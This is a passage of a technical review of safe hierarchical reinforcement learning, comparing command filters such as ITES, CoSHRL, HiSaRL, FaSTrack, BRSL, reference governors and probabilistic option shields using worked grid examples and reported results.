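| C-shaped maze | 500 | 25 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 0.38, cost 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 500 | 200 | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 183 ± 16.5 | 0.05, cost 154 |
| SafePusher | 100 | 25 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 0.05, cost 54.7 |

The limits are generous if the robot is meant never to enter the unsafe set. They let the robot spend 5 per cent of an episode too close to a wall in the C-shaped maze and 40 per cent in the W-shaped one, and they let the object spend a quarter of the episode in SafePusher's hazard. In one Safety Gym task, a rival method called SafeDreamer finished with a cost of 0 and a reward of 6.6, while ITES finished with a cost of 21.7 and a reward of 18.3. Gorbov and colleagues regard SafeDreamer's caution as suboptimal because the cost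 limit there was 40, and they are right under the benchmark's rules.

Five seeds are enough to establish the difference in success, because the gap between 0.88 and 0.38 in the C-shaped maze is far larger than the variation between runs. Several of the single-policy methods never reached the goal, and they kept their costs low in that maze mainly by standing still.

The claim about cost has weaker support. The ITES paper says that the method meets the safety budget of 25 consistently across seeds, but the figures for the C-shaped maze contradict this if the ± is a standard deviation between seeds. The mean cost there is 15.2 and the reported deviation is 17.3. Five costs between 0 and 25 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 14, so at least one run must have gone over the budget. (If the spread is between episodes, at least one episode did.) A standard 95 per cent confidence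 interval for the mean cost extends to about 37 in the C-shaped maze and 203 in the W-shaped one, both over the budget, but only to about 14 in SafePusher. In the abstract of the journal version, Gorbov and colleagues claim only that mean costs stayed below the budgets, which the table supports.

Comparing ITES with other hierarchies shows the effect of the safety terms more clearly, because a manager alone already solves much of the task. In the C-shaped maze, plain HRAC, HRAC with a cost multiplier on its manager, and ITES all reached the goal about nine times in ten, but Gorbov and colleagues report 42 per cent fewer cost violations for ITES. So at least in this maze, most of the advantage in success over single-policy methods seems to come from having a hierarchy, and the new terms mainly reduce the cost. In SafePusher, ITES also succeeded 18 per cent more often than HRAC.

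Gorbov and colleagues also compared ITES with Safe HIRO, a 2022 version of HIRO with an added safety layer. The task was CarRun, in which a simulated car should drive fast between two boundaries. ITES earned a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO 216, but Safe HIRO had the better safety score, −480 against −229 for ITES (lower is safer). Its safety layer needs a cost function with a usable gradient, such as one that includes the distance to the walls, so Safe HIRO had information that ITES did not have. Safe HIRO could not train on the version where cost was either 0 or 1.

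All of these results come from simulated robots among fixed hazards, with a simulator that labels every unsafe state correctly. They are good evidence that a manager can learn to avoid unsafe subgoals under those conditions. The experiments did not test whether the cost model still works when a robot meets an unfamiliar kind of hazard or its sensors mislabel one.

### Constraining one level at a time

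In the C-shaped maze, Gorbov and colleagues trained one version of ITES with safety terms only in the manager's loss and another with safety terms only in the worker's. The manager's terms reduced cost substantially, and adding the worker's terms reduced it further. Cost varied more between runs when only the manager was constrained, because the robot could still break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

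In the Safety Gym task PointGoal1, a single policy trained with imagined steps and no manager had much higher safety costs than ITES. It could look only 10 steps ahead, because the world model's predictions diverge over longer horizons, and the danger might lie further off. A manager that sets a subgoal every 10 steps keeps the worker's whole task within that range.

In the maze experiment, which again used five seeds, this manager couldn't make up for an unconstrained worker. But the manager's constraints were only penalties, and it had to learn the costs of its commands while the worker was still changing. A filter that could refuse commands, and that had good estimates of a fully trained worker's costs, might do better.

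### Pricing each link for the actual worker

*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) presented an earlier system, CoSHRL, that came close to that arrangement. Its worker trains first and then stays fixed. The worker learns to travel between nearby states by the shortest route around solid obstacles, but it ignores hazards, which it can pass through at a cost. A separate network learns to estimate the cost of this worker's trips, and the estimates don't go out of date because the worker no longer changes.

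CoSHRL's upper level is a search algorithm instead of a learned manager. It grows a tree of waypoints from the start by repeatedly sampling a new state and trying to link it to a nearby one already in the tree. Before adding a link, it sums the estimated costs of every link from the start to the new state, and it rejects the link if the total exceeds the limit K. CoSHRL therefore masks unsafe commands, in terms of the four forms of filter, whereas ITES only discourages them.

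On the grid with K = 0, the search would reject a direct link from the start to (4,0) but accept the route through (0,2) and (4,2) to (4,0). The worker is trained without a safety term, so the manager makes the trip safe by choosing waypoints that the worker happens to travel between safely.

The network estimates the whole distribution of a link's cost, so the limit can apply to a statistic other than the average. Lu and colleagues use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of trips. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and a smaller α gives more weight to bad outcomes. Ignoring repeated slips, the near detour on the grid has a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. Its average cost is 0.1, its worst half averages 0.2, and its worst tenth averages 1. With a limit of 0.15, the detour passes at α = 1 but fails at α = 0.5.

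CoSHRL combines the cost distributions of successive links by convolution, which is correct if the costs are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the worker arrives at each waypoint in the same condition every time. It fails if a robot, like the one on the track, sometimes arrives too fast to stop, because the cost of the next link then depends on how the last one ended.

Lu and colleagues prove that any path the search returns is within the limit, and that the path becomes as good as the best one within the limit as the number of samples grows. The theorem takes the learned costs as given, so whether the robot keeps to the limit depends on how accurate those estimates are, which the experiments test. In a maze with two hazards, where each hazardous step costs 1, CoSHRL reached the goal on nearly every run. It exceeded limits of 4, 7 and 10 on 4, 6 and 6 per cent of runs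 respectively. They could change the limit without retraining the worker, because only the search uses the limit.

In a harder version, each hazardous step had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the limit was 10. The last row of the table shows SORB, an earlier planner from 2019 with the same kind of worker but no cost limit.

| Method | Runs over the limit | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Mean path length |
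|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 16% | 14.67 | 47.83 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 11% | 13.22 | 48.58 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 7% | 12.11 | 48.60 |
| SORB | 30.5% | 15.14 | 52.98 |

Greater caution more than halved the share of runs over the limit and lengthened the path by less than 2 per cent. But the strictest setting was supposed to keep the worst tenth of runs at or below 10, and they averaged 12.11. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarse approximation of severe outcomes, which matter most for safety but are the rarest in training.

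The most relevant result comes from a maze with a hazard in the middle, where the agent observed only first-person images. With K = 0, which forbids the hazard altogether, 2 of 100 runs broke the limit. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent, but the unconstrained methods had costs over 8 on more than half of their runs. Checking the manager's commands was nearly enough here, even though the worker did not account for safety. But the worker was also easy to predict, because it moved a fixed distance north, south, east or west and had no momentum or legs to control, unlike the ITES robot.

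CoSHRL also assumes that the worker nearly always reaches its waypoints. Lu and colleagues argue that the worker will recover from a failed action and just take more steps. But extra steps in a hazard add to the safety cost, and a worker that recovers by an unusual route may pass through places that the estimate didn't include.

Later work changed the worker as well. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that fine-tunes the worker to avoid unsafe actions, though again as a soft constraint. The system also builds a graph of waypoints and drops every link whose expected cost is above a cutoff. A cutoff for each link is simpler than CoSHRL's running total, but it doesn't limit the risk that builds up over many links. A shield that checks each trip separately has the same limitation.

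### A safe plan and a safe system

CoSHRL checks its waypoints before the robot sets off and doesn't intervene if the worker strays from them. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022) had already pointed out in *HiSaRL* that a safe plan isn't enough, because a low-level controller may not follow it exactly, and one trained by reinforcement learning quite often finds an unexpected way to its goal. In their example, a sweeping robot must reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. A planner with a map sets subgoals along a safe path around the cats, but the worker drifts off the path and hits a cat.

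HiSaRL starts with a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a controlled system settles down. Let x be the robot's state relative to its subgoal. The function V(x) is 0 at the subgoal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the worker takes towards the subgoal. The states where V is below some constant C form a region of attraction. A robot that starts in this region and heads for the subgoal can't leave, because V would have to rise. HiSaRL learns V as a neural network from records of the worker's movements, without a model of the robot's dynamics.

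The planner rejects any subgoal whose region contains an obstacle. If V is straight-line distance on the grid and C is just above 1, each region consists of a cell and its direct neighbours. The planner then rejects (2,1) because it is next to the hazard, which rules out the near detour. It keeps the wide detour if the subgoals are one cell apart. A single subgoal at (4,0) would need a region large enough to include the start, and that region would contain the hazard.

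HiSaRL also monitors the robot as it moves and can change a command partway through. The robot heads for the next subgoal as long as it is inside the region around either the previous subgoal or the next one. If it leaves both regions, the shield redirects the worker to the previous subgoal. This fallback reuses an earlier command, so no separate safe controller is needed. Its weakness is that the shield reacts only after the robot has left both regions, where the Lyapunov argument no longer guarantees that it will return.

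The evidence from 2022 is encouraging but small-scale. Xiong and colleagues trained five versions of V and checked the Lyapunov conditions on 200,000 recorded transitions. The conditions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of transitions, and on 0.3 per cent for the worst version. If failures are independent, a robot that takes 100 steps at the worst rate has about a one in four chance of at least one failure, although a single failure doesn't necessarily take it out of the region. Over 1,000 simulations on each of several tasks, including flying and changing lanes, the protected system had significantly fewer safety violations than the same kind of hierarchy without protection.

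They also attacked the system while the robot passed between cats, one of which it would hit if it strayed more than 30 centimetres from its plan. When they disturbed only the worker's view of its position, by up to 4 centimetres, the robot stayed within 15 centimetres of the plan. The first collision occurred when they disturbed that view by 4 centimetres on 60 per cent of the steps and also fed false inputs to the Lyapunov function. The shield is much easier to defeat when an error affects both the worker and the monitor, as it would with a faulty position sensor.

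A later result casts some doubt on how well the approach works on harder tasks. In Gorbov and Panov's SG-Safe, which is closely related to the earlier method SPEIS, one policy proposes intermediate goals and another learns to use them to pursue the final goal safely. On a simulated driving task, SG-Safe succeeded in 90 per cent of runs and collided in 3 per cent. Lyapunov-RRT, a planner by Xiong, Jagannathan and two colleagues, succeeded in 34 per cent and collided in 51 per cent, although it had full information about the environment. The comparison did not include HiSaRL, so the poor result may be due more to that planner than to Lyapunov functions in general.

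Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their learned function V gives no verifiable guarantee, because checking it on recorded movements does not cover unrecorded ones. They propose combining the method with verification tools when the robot's dynamics are easy to model.

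## Checking the whole execution with reachable sets or simulation

With a model of the robot, the filter can go beyond checking recorded movements and compute every state the robot might pass through while following a command. It can then refuse the command, before the worker receives it, if any of those states is unsafe. As with the any-route value, this is useful only if something limits how far the worker can stray.

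### A bound on how far the worker strays

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes such a limit for vehicles that have to plan quickly among unfamiliar obstacles. Its planner ignores most of the physics and plans a path for an imaginary marker, such as a point that moves in any direction at up to 0.5 metres per second. A controller then makes the real vehicle follow the marker. The planner corresponds to the manager, the controller to the worker, and a stretch of the marker's path to a command. The vehicle can't follow the marker exactly because it has inertia and the wind pushes it about.

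To find out how far it can stray, Herbert and colleagues treat the chase as a pursuit-evasion game. The vehicle tries to keep the gap small, while the marker and the wind, within their limits, try to make it as large as possible. A real planner isn't trying to escape, but a bound that holds against the worst marker also holds for every path the planner might choose. Let r be the vehicle's state relative to the marker and l(r) the size of the gap. The value of the game is

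V(r) = max over marker and wind, min over the vehicle's controls, of the largest l(r_t) at any later time t.

V(r) is therefore the largest gap that will ever occur starting from r if both sides play perfectly. The minimum of V is the tracking error bound, and the states with that value form a region around the marker that the vehicle can always stay inside. Herbert and colleagues compute V in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and store it as a table, along with the vehicle's best response in each state.

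The robot on the straight track shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose that at each step the robot moves first and the marker then moves by at most one column. A robot that could change speed at will would never be more than 1 column away, because it could step onto the marker every time. The track robot can change its speed by only 1 per step. If it steps left onto the marker and the marker then moves right, it can't follow immediately, because it would have to switch from speed −1 to speed 1. Its tracking error bound is 2 columns, which it can guarantee by standing still when the gap is 0 or 1 and taking one step towards the marker when the gap is 2.

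The bound lasts because V(r) is the largest gap over the whole future. The future from a later moment is only part of that, so it can't contain a larger gap, and V never rises as long as the vehicle follows its best response. If the marker's motion or the wind is less adverse than the worst case, the vehicle's task only gets easier.

Before planning, the system enlarges every obstacle by the bound, and the planner keeps the marker out of the enlarged obstacles. Throughout the trip, the vehicle stays within the bound of the marker, so it could hit an obstacle only if the marker were inside the enlarged obstacle, which an approved plan avoids. This argument doesn't depend on how the planner chose the path, so it would also hold for a manager trained by reinforcement learning.

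Suppose a corridor is 0.8 m wide and the robot is small enough to treat as a point. With a tracking error bound of 0.3 m, each wall is enlarged by 0.3 m, which leaves the marker a strip 0.2 m wide down the middle. If the marker runs along the edge of the strip, 0.3 m from a wall, the robot can at worst touch that wall. With a bound of 0.5 m, the enlarged walls overlap by 0.2 m, so the filter rejects every plan through the corridor, even if a robot that kept to the middle would in practice get through.

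The proof works because the command specifies where the marker should be at each moment, which leaves the worker little freedom. A distant subgoal such as (4,0) doesn't specify this, so the proof would not apply to it. FaSTrack also constrains the worker directly. The vehicle may use any controller, including a learned one, while it is well inside the bound, but it must switch to the stored best response at the edge. Checking the manager's commands is enough here only because of this switch.

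In a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) simulated three vehicles that discovered obstacles as they moved. All three stayed within their bounds, including a quadrotor that had a 0.9 m bound and flew in the worst wind the model allowed. These runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because the simulated vehicles obeyed the same equations that produced the bounds. The planners were all standard algorithms, not learned managers.

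### Reachable sets from recorded motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) presents BRSL, a method that doesn't need equations for the robot's dynamics. The agent proposes a short plan of several actions at a time, and BRSL filters these plans. For each step of a plan, it computes a forward reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at that step, given the planned actions and any noise within fixed limits.

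The filter relies on a record instead of a model. Beforehand, the robot takes 500 steps with random controls in an empty environment. For each planned action u, the filter fits a linear map M to this record, which predicts the next state from the current one, and updates the reachable set R:

R_next = M(R, u) + W + E + G.

W is the noise, E covers the largest errors that the linear map makes on the recorded steps, and G is a margin for states and actions that were not recorded. Adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other, so the sum is usually larger than either set. G extends Lδ/2 to either side in each dimension, where L limits how sharply the robot's response can change and δ is the greatest distance from any possible state and action to the nearest recorded one.

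In the corridor, suppose the robot starts in the middle and each step widens the reachable set by 0.05 m on either side. After six steps the set is 0.6 m wide and still fits, but after eight it fills the corridor. The set keeps growing because BRSL assumes a fixed list of actions, whereas FaSTrack's vehicle keeps correcting its course. BRSL therefore uses short plans of 8 steps for a small wheeled robot and 11 for a quadrotor, at ten steps per second. The robot carries out only the first action, then the agent proposes a new plan from wherever the robot ends up.

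When a reachable set touches an obstacle, the filter tries to repair the plan before rejecting it. The collision check is a small optimisation problem whose solution is a number v, and the reachable set and obstacle overlap exactly when v is 1 or less. The filter calculates how v would change if each action changed slightly, shifts the actions in the direction that raises v, and recomputes the sets. It repeats this until the whole plan is clear of obstacles or time runs out. Of the four forms of filter, this is the one that replaces the agent's choice with a similar one, although the search doesn't guarantee finding the nearest safe plan.

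Even when a plan's reachable sets are clear, the filter approves it only if it ends with the robot stopped. On the track, the plan "speed 1, then speed 2" carries the robot past column 3 and over the drop once braking is included, so the filter rejects it. The plan "speed 1 three times, then stop" ends at rest in column 3 and passes. The designer no longer has to know the right speed limit for the subgoal, because the braking steps show whether the robot arrives too fast.

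Selim and colleagues prove by induction that this rule also keeps the robot safe from one plan to the next. The robot starts at rest in a safe place. Suppose it has a safe plan at some step. If the filter finds a new safe plan in time, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the robot finishes the old plan, which ends in a stop, and stays there. The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, since a moving obstacle could hit a stopped robot. Plans for aircraft that can't hover need a different ending, such as circling.

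Selim and colleagues compared the method with the same learning agent without a filter. The speeds in the table are in metres per second.

| Simulated robot | Collision rate without filter | Collision rate with BRSL | Mean speed without filter | Mean speed with BRSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 48% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Quadrotor | 59% | 0% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Point robot on a circular path | 11.4% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
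| Six-rotor drone in wind | 63% | 0% | 3.94 | 3.81 |

The collisions disappeared, with a small loss of speed. But the wheeled robot reached its goal in only 57 per cent of episodes, against 42 per cent without the filter, so it often stayed safe without finishing the task. The quadrotor figures should be read with some caution. Without a filter, its goal rate was 54 per cent and its collision rate 59 per cent. An episode ends with either event, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100 per cent if they describe the same set of episodes.

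Two rival safety methods had no collisions on the other robots, but on the six-rotor drone they collided in 2 and 7 per cent of cases. BRSL's 500 recorded steps came from flights in wind, which probably helped. Its safety proof holds only under the method's main assumption, that the recorded steps represent how the robot behaves later and the estimates of L and δ are right. Even the point robot has two velocities and two accelerations, and 500 points spread evenly over these four dimensions give fewer than five values in each. Selim and colleagues found that 500 steps were enough in practice and left it to later work to determine how many a guarantee needs.

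In a hierarchy, one advantage of treating the robot as a black box is that the reachable sets describe what the current worker does rather than what the best worker could do. The quadrotor agent, for example, commands a velocity, which a lower-level controller turns into rotor speeds. The record shows how the robot responds with that controller in place. If the worker trains further, the designer has to make a new record.

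### Changing a setpoint only as far as is safe

Command filters have a longer history in control engineering. A controller steers a system toward a setpoint, or reference, such as a target temperature or position. Garone and Nicotra (2014), in *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints*, describe the reference governor as an add-on to an existing control system. It changes the setpoint but not the controller, much as a command filter changes the subgoal but not the worker.

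*Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) defines O∞ as the set of pairs (x, v) for which a system that starts in state x, with the setpoint held at v, satisfies the constraints at all later times. This covers the whole response, including any overshoot before the system settles.

If the requested setpoint r would break a constraint, the governor moves part of the way towards it. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses the rule

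v_n = v_{n−1} + κ(r_n − v_{n−1}).

At each time n, the governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair of the current state and the new setpoint v_n lies in a version of O∞ that includes a margin for errors. Setting κ = 1 passes the request on unchanged, and κ = 0 keeps the old setpoint.

Suppose a robot stands at 0 with a wall at 4 m, and the manager's subgoal is 3.6 m. The worker overshoots every change of setpoint by a quarter of the distance. If the robot were sent straight to 3.6 m, it would overshoot towards 4.5 m and hit the wall, although the destination is safe. The governor instead sets 3.2 m first, so the robot peaks at exactly 4 m. Once the robot has settled at 3.2 m, the remaining step of 0.4 m overshoots by only 0.1 m, so the governor can pass on the original subgoal, which the robot reaches later than it would have without the wall.

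The governor always has a safe choice as long as it started with one. If the pair was in O∞ at the previous step, holding the same setpoint continues a response the governor has already checked. The old setpoint is a fallback, like the stop at the end of a BRSL plan. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) makes this argument conditional on a fixed prediction model, and a worker that is still learning would break that condition.

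*Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) requires the system to satisfy the constraints both on the way and at the point where it comes to rest. These are the same two requirements as a safe route and a safe destination.

Predicting the response is easy for linear systems and hard for most others. *A Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems with Disturbance Inputs* (2019) predicts a nonlinear system with a linear model and adds a bound on the prediction error. Garone and Nicotra convert the constraints into an upper limit on a Lyapunov function, the kind of function HiSaRL learns from data. They then move the setpoint slowly enough to keep the function below that limit, so they don't need to predict the path. A neural-network worker rarely has an error bound or a proven Lyapunov function, so the designer would have to establish one first.

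### Simulating one future

Where a simulator exists, the simplest check is to run the command in it. On the grid, one simulated run of the distance-driven worker is enough to rule out the command (4,0). But when slips are random, a single run shows only one possible outcome. A run of the near detour looks safe nine times in ten, and there is a 12 per cent chance that twenty runs all look safe. A forward reachable set contains the hazard if a single slip can lead there, so a filter based on it would reject the near detour.

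*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses simulation to filter commands for an electricity network. An upper-level policy proposes an abstract action, either to disconnect a particular line or to do nothing. The shield simulates the network one step ahead and calculates the loading of every line as a fraction of its thermal limit. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield substitutes another action. The lower level only runs this check and executes the resulting action, so no trained worker chooses how to carry it out.

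In the stress test, Malik took a line out of service and measured how long each controller kept a small network running, up to 200 steps. The figures are averages over 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

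The shield tripled the single policy's survival time, so even one step of simulation is useful. But with the shield on, the highest loading still averaged 1.14, over the limit of 1. This result, in the second row, contradicts Malik's description of safety as a property that the shield enforces at runtime regardless of the policy. A one-step check can approve an action that causes an overload later, and after an outage there may be no action that keeps every line within its limit. The simulation also leaves out the disturbances, such as changes in demand, that appear in Malik's equation for the network.

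The results in the third row are much better, but the shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement must come from the upper-level policy and its short menu of actions. Malik did not report results for the hierarchy without the shield in this test. On a much larger network, the single policy also survived all 200 steps, with a highest loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the hierarchy with a safety filter and 0.98 for the hierarchy alone. These results only weakly support Malik's conclusion that a single policy is insufficient.

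The paper is also unfinished in places. It sets the loading limit at 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and describes the substitute action both as the safe action closest to the proposal and as doing nothing. Doing nothing is risky after an outage because it may overload a line. Malik leaves multi-step simulation to future work, but a manager whose commands last for many steps would need it from the start.

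### Models, computing time and caution

The stronger guarantees require more assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the vehicle senses its surroundings perfectly and that the detailed model matches the real vehicle. If the wind blows harder than the model allows, the tracking error bound no longer holds. The vehicle also has to detect obstacles early enough. If the marker can stop instantly, the sensor's range must be at least the tracking error bound plus the distance the marker can cover in one planning step.

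The computation is heavy, though most of it happens in advance. For a simulated car with five state variables, Chen and colleagues solved the game on a grid of about 55 million points, which took 23 hours on a desktop computer. A sixth variable with 30 grid values would increase that to about a month. They handled quadrotors with eight and ten variables by splitting the problem into parts with at most four, but the eight-variable quadrotor still took 30 hours and 17 GB of memory. The four-legged robot in the ITES experiments has eight joints, so its joint angles and speeds alone make 16 variables, too many to solve the game on a grid. Once the table was computed, the car needed only about 2 milliseconds to look up its control.

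BRSL, by contrast, needs only 500 steps of preparation but does more computation for each decision. On the six-rotor drone, each decision took 72 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 35, so some would overrun a 100-millisecond time step. The time limit on the search for a safe plan handles those cases.

A cautious bound is most restrictive where space is tight. Chen and colleagues' quadrotor with eight variables strayed by less than 0.45 m in its test flight, against a bound of at least 1.11 m. That bound would rule out a corridor 2 m wide, although a vehicle that strays by 0.45 m would have 1.1 m to spare there. Their marker could accelerate so freely that they found no bound that held permanently, so they used one that starts small and grows with time. The flight took 13.4 seconds with this bound, compared with 14.6 seconds with a constant one.

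Restricting the planner can also reduce the bound on tracking error. Yin, Bujarbaruah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Based Planner-Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees*, require X̂ + O ⊆ X for safety, where X̂ is the set of states the planner may use, O is the set of possible tracking errors, and X is the safe set. Enlarging X̂ tends to enlarge O, because the worker must follow more varied commands. The researchers therefore choose the planner's limits and the error bound together, to leave the planner as much room as possible.

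*Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach* (Jeong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) lets the marker's top speed change during the trip. A neural network learns the tracking error bound for each top speed, and the marker slows down near obstacles. If a slower marker brought the bound down from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, the corridor would be usable again. Over 20 simulated runs with a car, the original FaSTrack averaged 37.3 seconds and the adjustable version 22.5 seconds, and neither collided. A planner with no guarantee took 10.9 seconds but crashed in 35 per cent of runs.

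Training the network for the car took about ten and a half hours, and the network only approximates V. When Jeong and colleagues compared their method with the standard one, the learned bounds were conservative, but they have not proved that this always holds. Twenty runs without a crash are also compatible with a true crash rate of more than 10 per cent.

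## The probability that an option completes safely

A manager without a simulator or a model of its robot can still learn from experience how often each option leads to an unsafe step. Ascari and colleagues' reweighting method, Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), estimates the probability that the worker will complete a whole option without an unsafe step. It extends an earlier shield that checks one action at a time.

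### Checking one action with logic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) writes the safety check as a short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The program combines the agent's action probabilities, sensor readings and a few rules about danger. In the paper's driving example, the sensors put the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and a rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then reweights the agent's actions by their safety, as POS does for options.

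If the safety probabilities are right, reweighting never makes a choice riskier on average. Let p be the safety of an action drawn from the original policy. After reweighting, the average safety is

E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p],

and a variance can't be negative. The gain is large when the available actions differ a lot in safety, and zero when they are all equally risky.

The designer only has to write rules about immediate danger, which is much easier than modelling the whole environment, but the shield does not look further ahead. Yang and colleagues tested it in a racing game where driving onto the grass was a violation. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's speed. Even with perfect sensors, a conventional masking shield led to 18 per cent more violations than no shield. The probabilistic shield halved the violations, but it was combined with a training penalty for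 unsafe policies, and in this game the penalty alone worked better than the shield's reweighting alone.

The program can look further ahead if the designer adds sensors and rules for later steps. Yang and colleagues tried this in a version of Pac-Man, with the following results. The violations are normalised, and there is no result for four steps.

| Steps ahead | Size of compiled program | Time per evaluation | Violations |
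|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – |

Looking ahead clearly helps, but an option that lasts 20 steps is far out of reach.

### From one step to a whole option

POS keeps the one-step check and learns the long-term part. Suppose that option o starts in state s₀ = s and runs for D steps. Its safety is the expected product of the step safeties,

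P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … × P(safe | s_{D−1}, a_{D−1})].

POS averages over the actions the option's own policy takes and the random outcomes that follow, so it scores the route this worker takes rather than the best available route.

On the grid, a move into the hazard has a step safety of 0, any other move from an exposed cell has 0.9, and all remaining moves have 1. Suppose for now that an option ends if the robot enters the hazard. The direct route then has a safety of 0, because its second move enters the hazard. The near detour has a safety of 0.9, because one of its moves starts in an exposed cell, and the wide detour has a safety of 1.

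To avoid listing every possible route, POS uses a recursion. After the first action a, the robot is in a new state s′, where the option ends with probability β(s′) or continues:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o))].

If the option ends, nothing more can go wrong under this command, so the second factor is 1. If it continues, the second factor is the probability that the rest of the option completes safely.

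Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if every execution of the option ends within some fixed number of steps N. If we start with any guess for the safety of every state and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, the guess affects the result only through executions that are still running. After k rounds, the results from two guesses therefore differ by at most the guesses' original difference times the probability that the option lasts more than k steps. After N rounds that probability is zero, so every guess gives the same answer.

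The time limit is necessary because the equation may not have a unique solution without it. For example, an option that stands still forever in a safe place has a step safety of 1 and never ends, so the equation only sets the option's safety equal to itself, and any number solves it. If an option ends after a set time, the state must also include the elapsed time, because β depends only on the state.

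The product can differ from the probability of staying safe. One route on the grid has two exposed moves, the first from (1,0) up to (1,1) and the second from (2,1). The robot avoids the hazard with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the recursion gives 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.819. This is too high because a slip on the first exposed move ends the option, and the recursion then counts no further risk. Ascari and colleagues assume that the safety of each step is independent of the others once the trajectory is known, but here the trajectory shows whether the robot slipped. The error disappears if the step check gives 0 or 1 for the move that the robot made.

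### Learning from each step

The recursion averages over next states, which requires transition probabilities that the manager doesn't have. POS replaces the average with the one next state that occurred, a technique called temporal-difference learning. After each step it computes a target

y = P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P̂(safe | s′, o)),

where P̂ is the current estimate, and moves P̂(safe | s, o) a fraction α of the way towards y.

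Suppose every estimate on the grid starts at 0.5, as in the version of POS that stores its estimates in a table. On the first trip along the direct route, the target at the start is 0.5, so the estimate there doesn't change. At (1,0) the target is 0, and with α = 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.45. The estimate at the start doesn't fall until the second trip, when it drops to 0.495. Even with α = 1, the robot has to enter the hazard twice before the manager's estimate at the start shows that the direct route is unsafe. The shield has no effect at first, because equal estimates cancel out in the reweighting formula.

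Some of these failures look avoidable. When the step check returns 0, the target is 0 whatever happens next, so the robot could record the result and stop before making the move. But POS learns from completed moves. It computes the step check throughout each option but doesn't use it to interrupt the worker, so the option runs until it ends.

Researchers call a learned estimate of this kind a safety critic. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one for single actions. Their method, SQRL, estimates the discounted probability of a future failure:

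Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The discount γ makes distant failures look unlikely. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure 30 steps away has a score of only 0.04. POS doesn't discount within an option, so it gives a failure on the last step the same weight as one on the first.

SQRL's estimate covers what happens after the current command, so it depends on the agent's later behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the data come from an unsafe early policy, even a safe action looks dangerous because unsafe ones follow it. They therefore train the critic on data from a policy that the critic already restricts. In POS, an option's safety depends only on the option and the environment, so Ascari and colleagues can train its critic on data from any manager.

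The disadvantage is that POS doesn't measure any danger that remains when the option ends, so an option that reaches column 3 of the straight track at speed 2 would get a perfect score.

### Reweighting or a threshold

Suppose the grid's manager has learned to favor short routes and picks the direct route, the near detour and the wide detour with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying these by the routes' probabilities of completing safely, 0, 0.9 and 1, gives 0, 0.27 and 0.1. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.37, gives the new probabilities.

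| Option | Safety | Original manager | After reweighting | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Near detour | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Wide detour | 1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Chance of entering the hazard | | 63% | 7% | 0% |

Reweighting removes most of the risk, but a chosen command is still unsafe about 7 per cent of the time. The threshold removes the risk completely, but every trip then takes 8 moves instead of an average of about 6.5.

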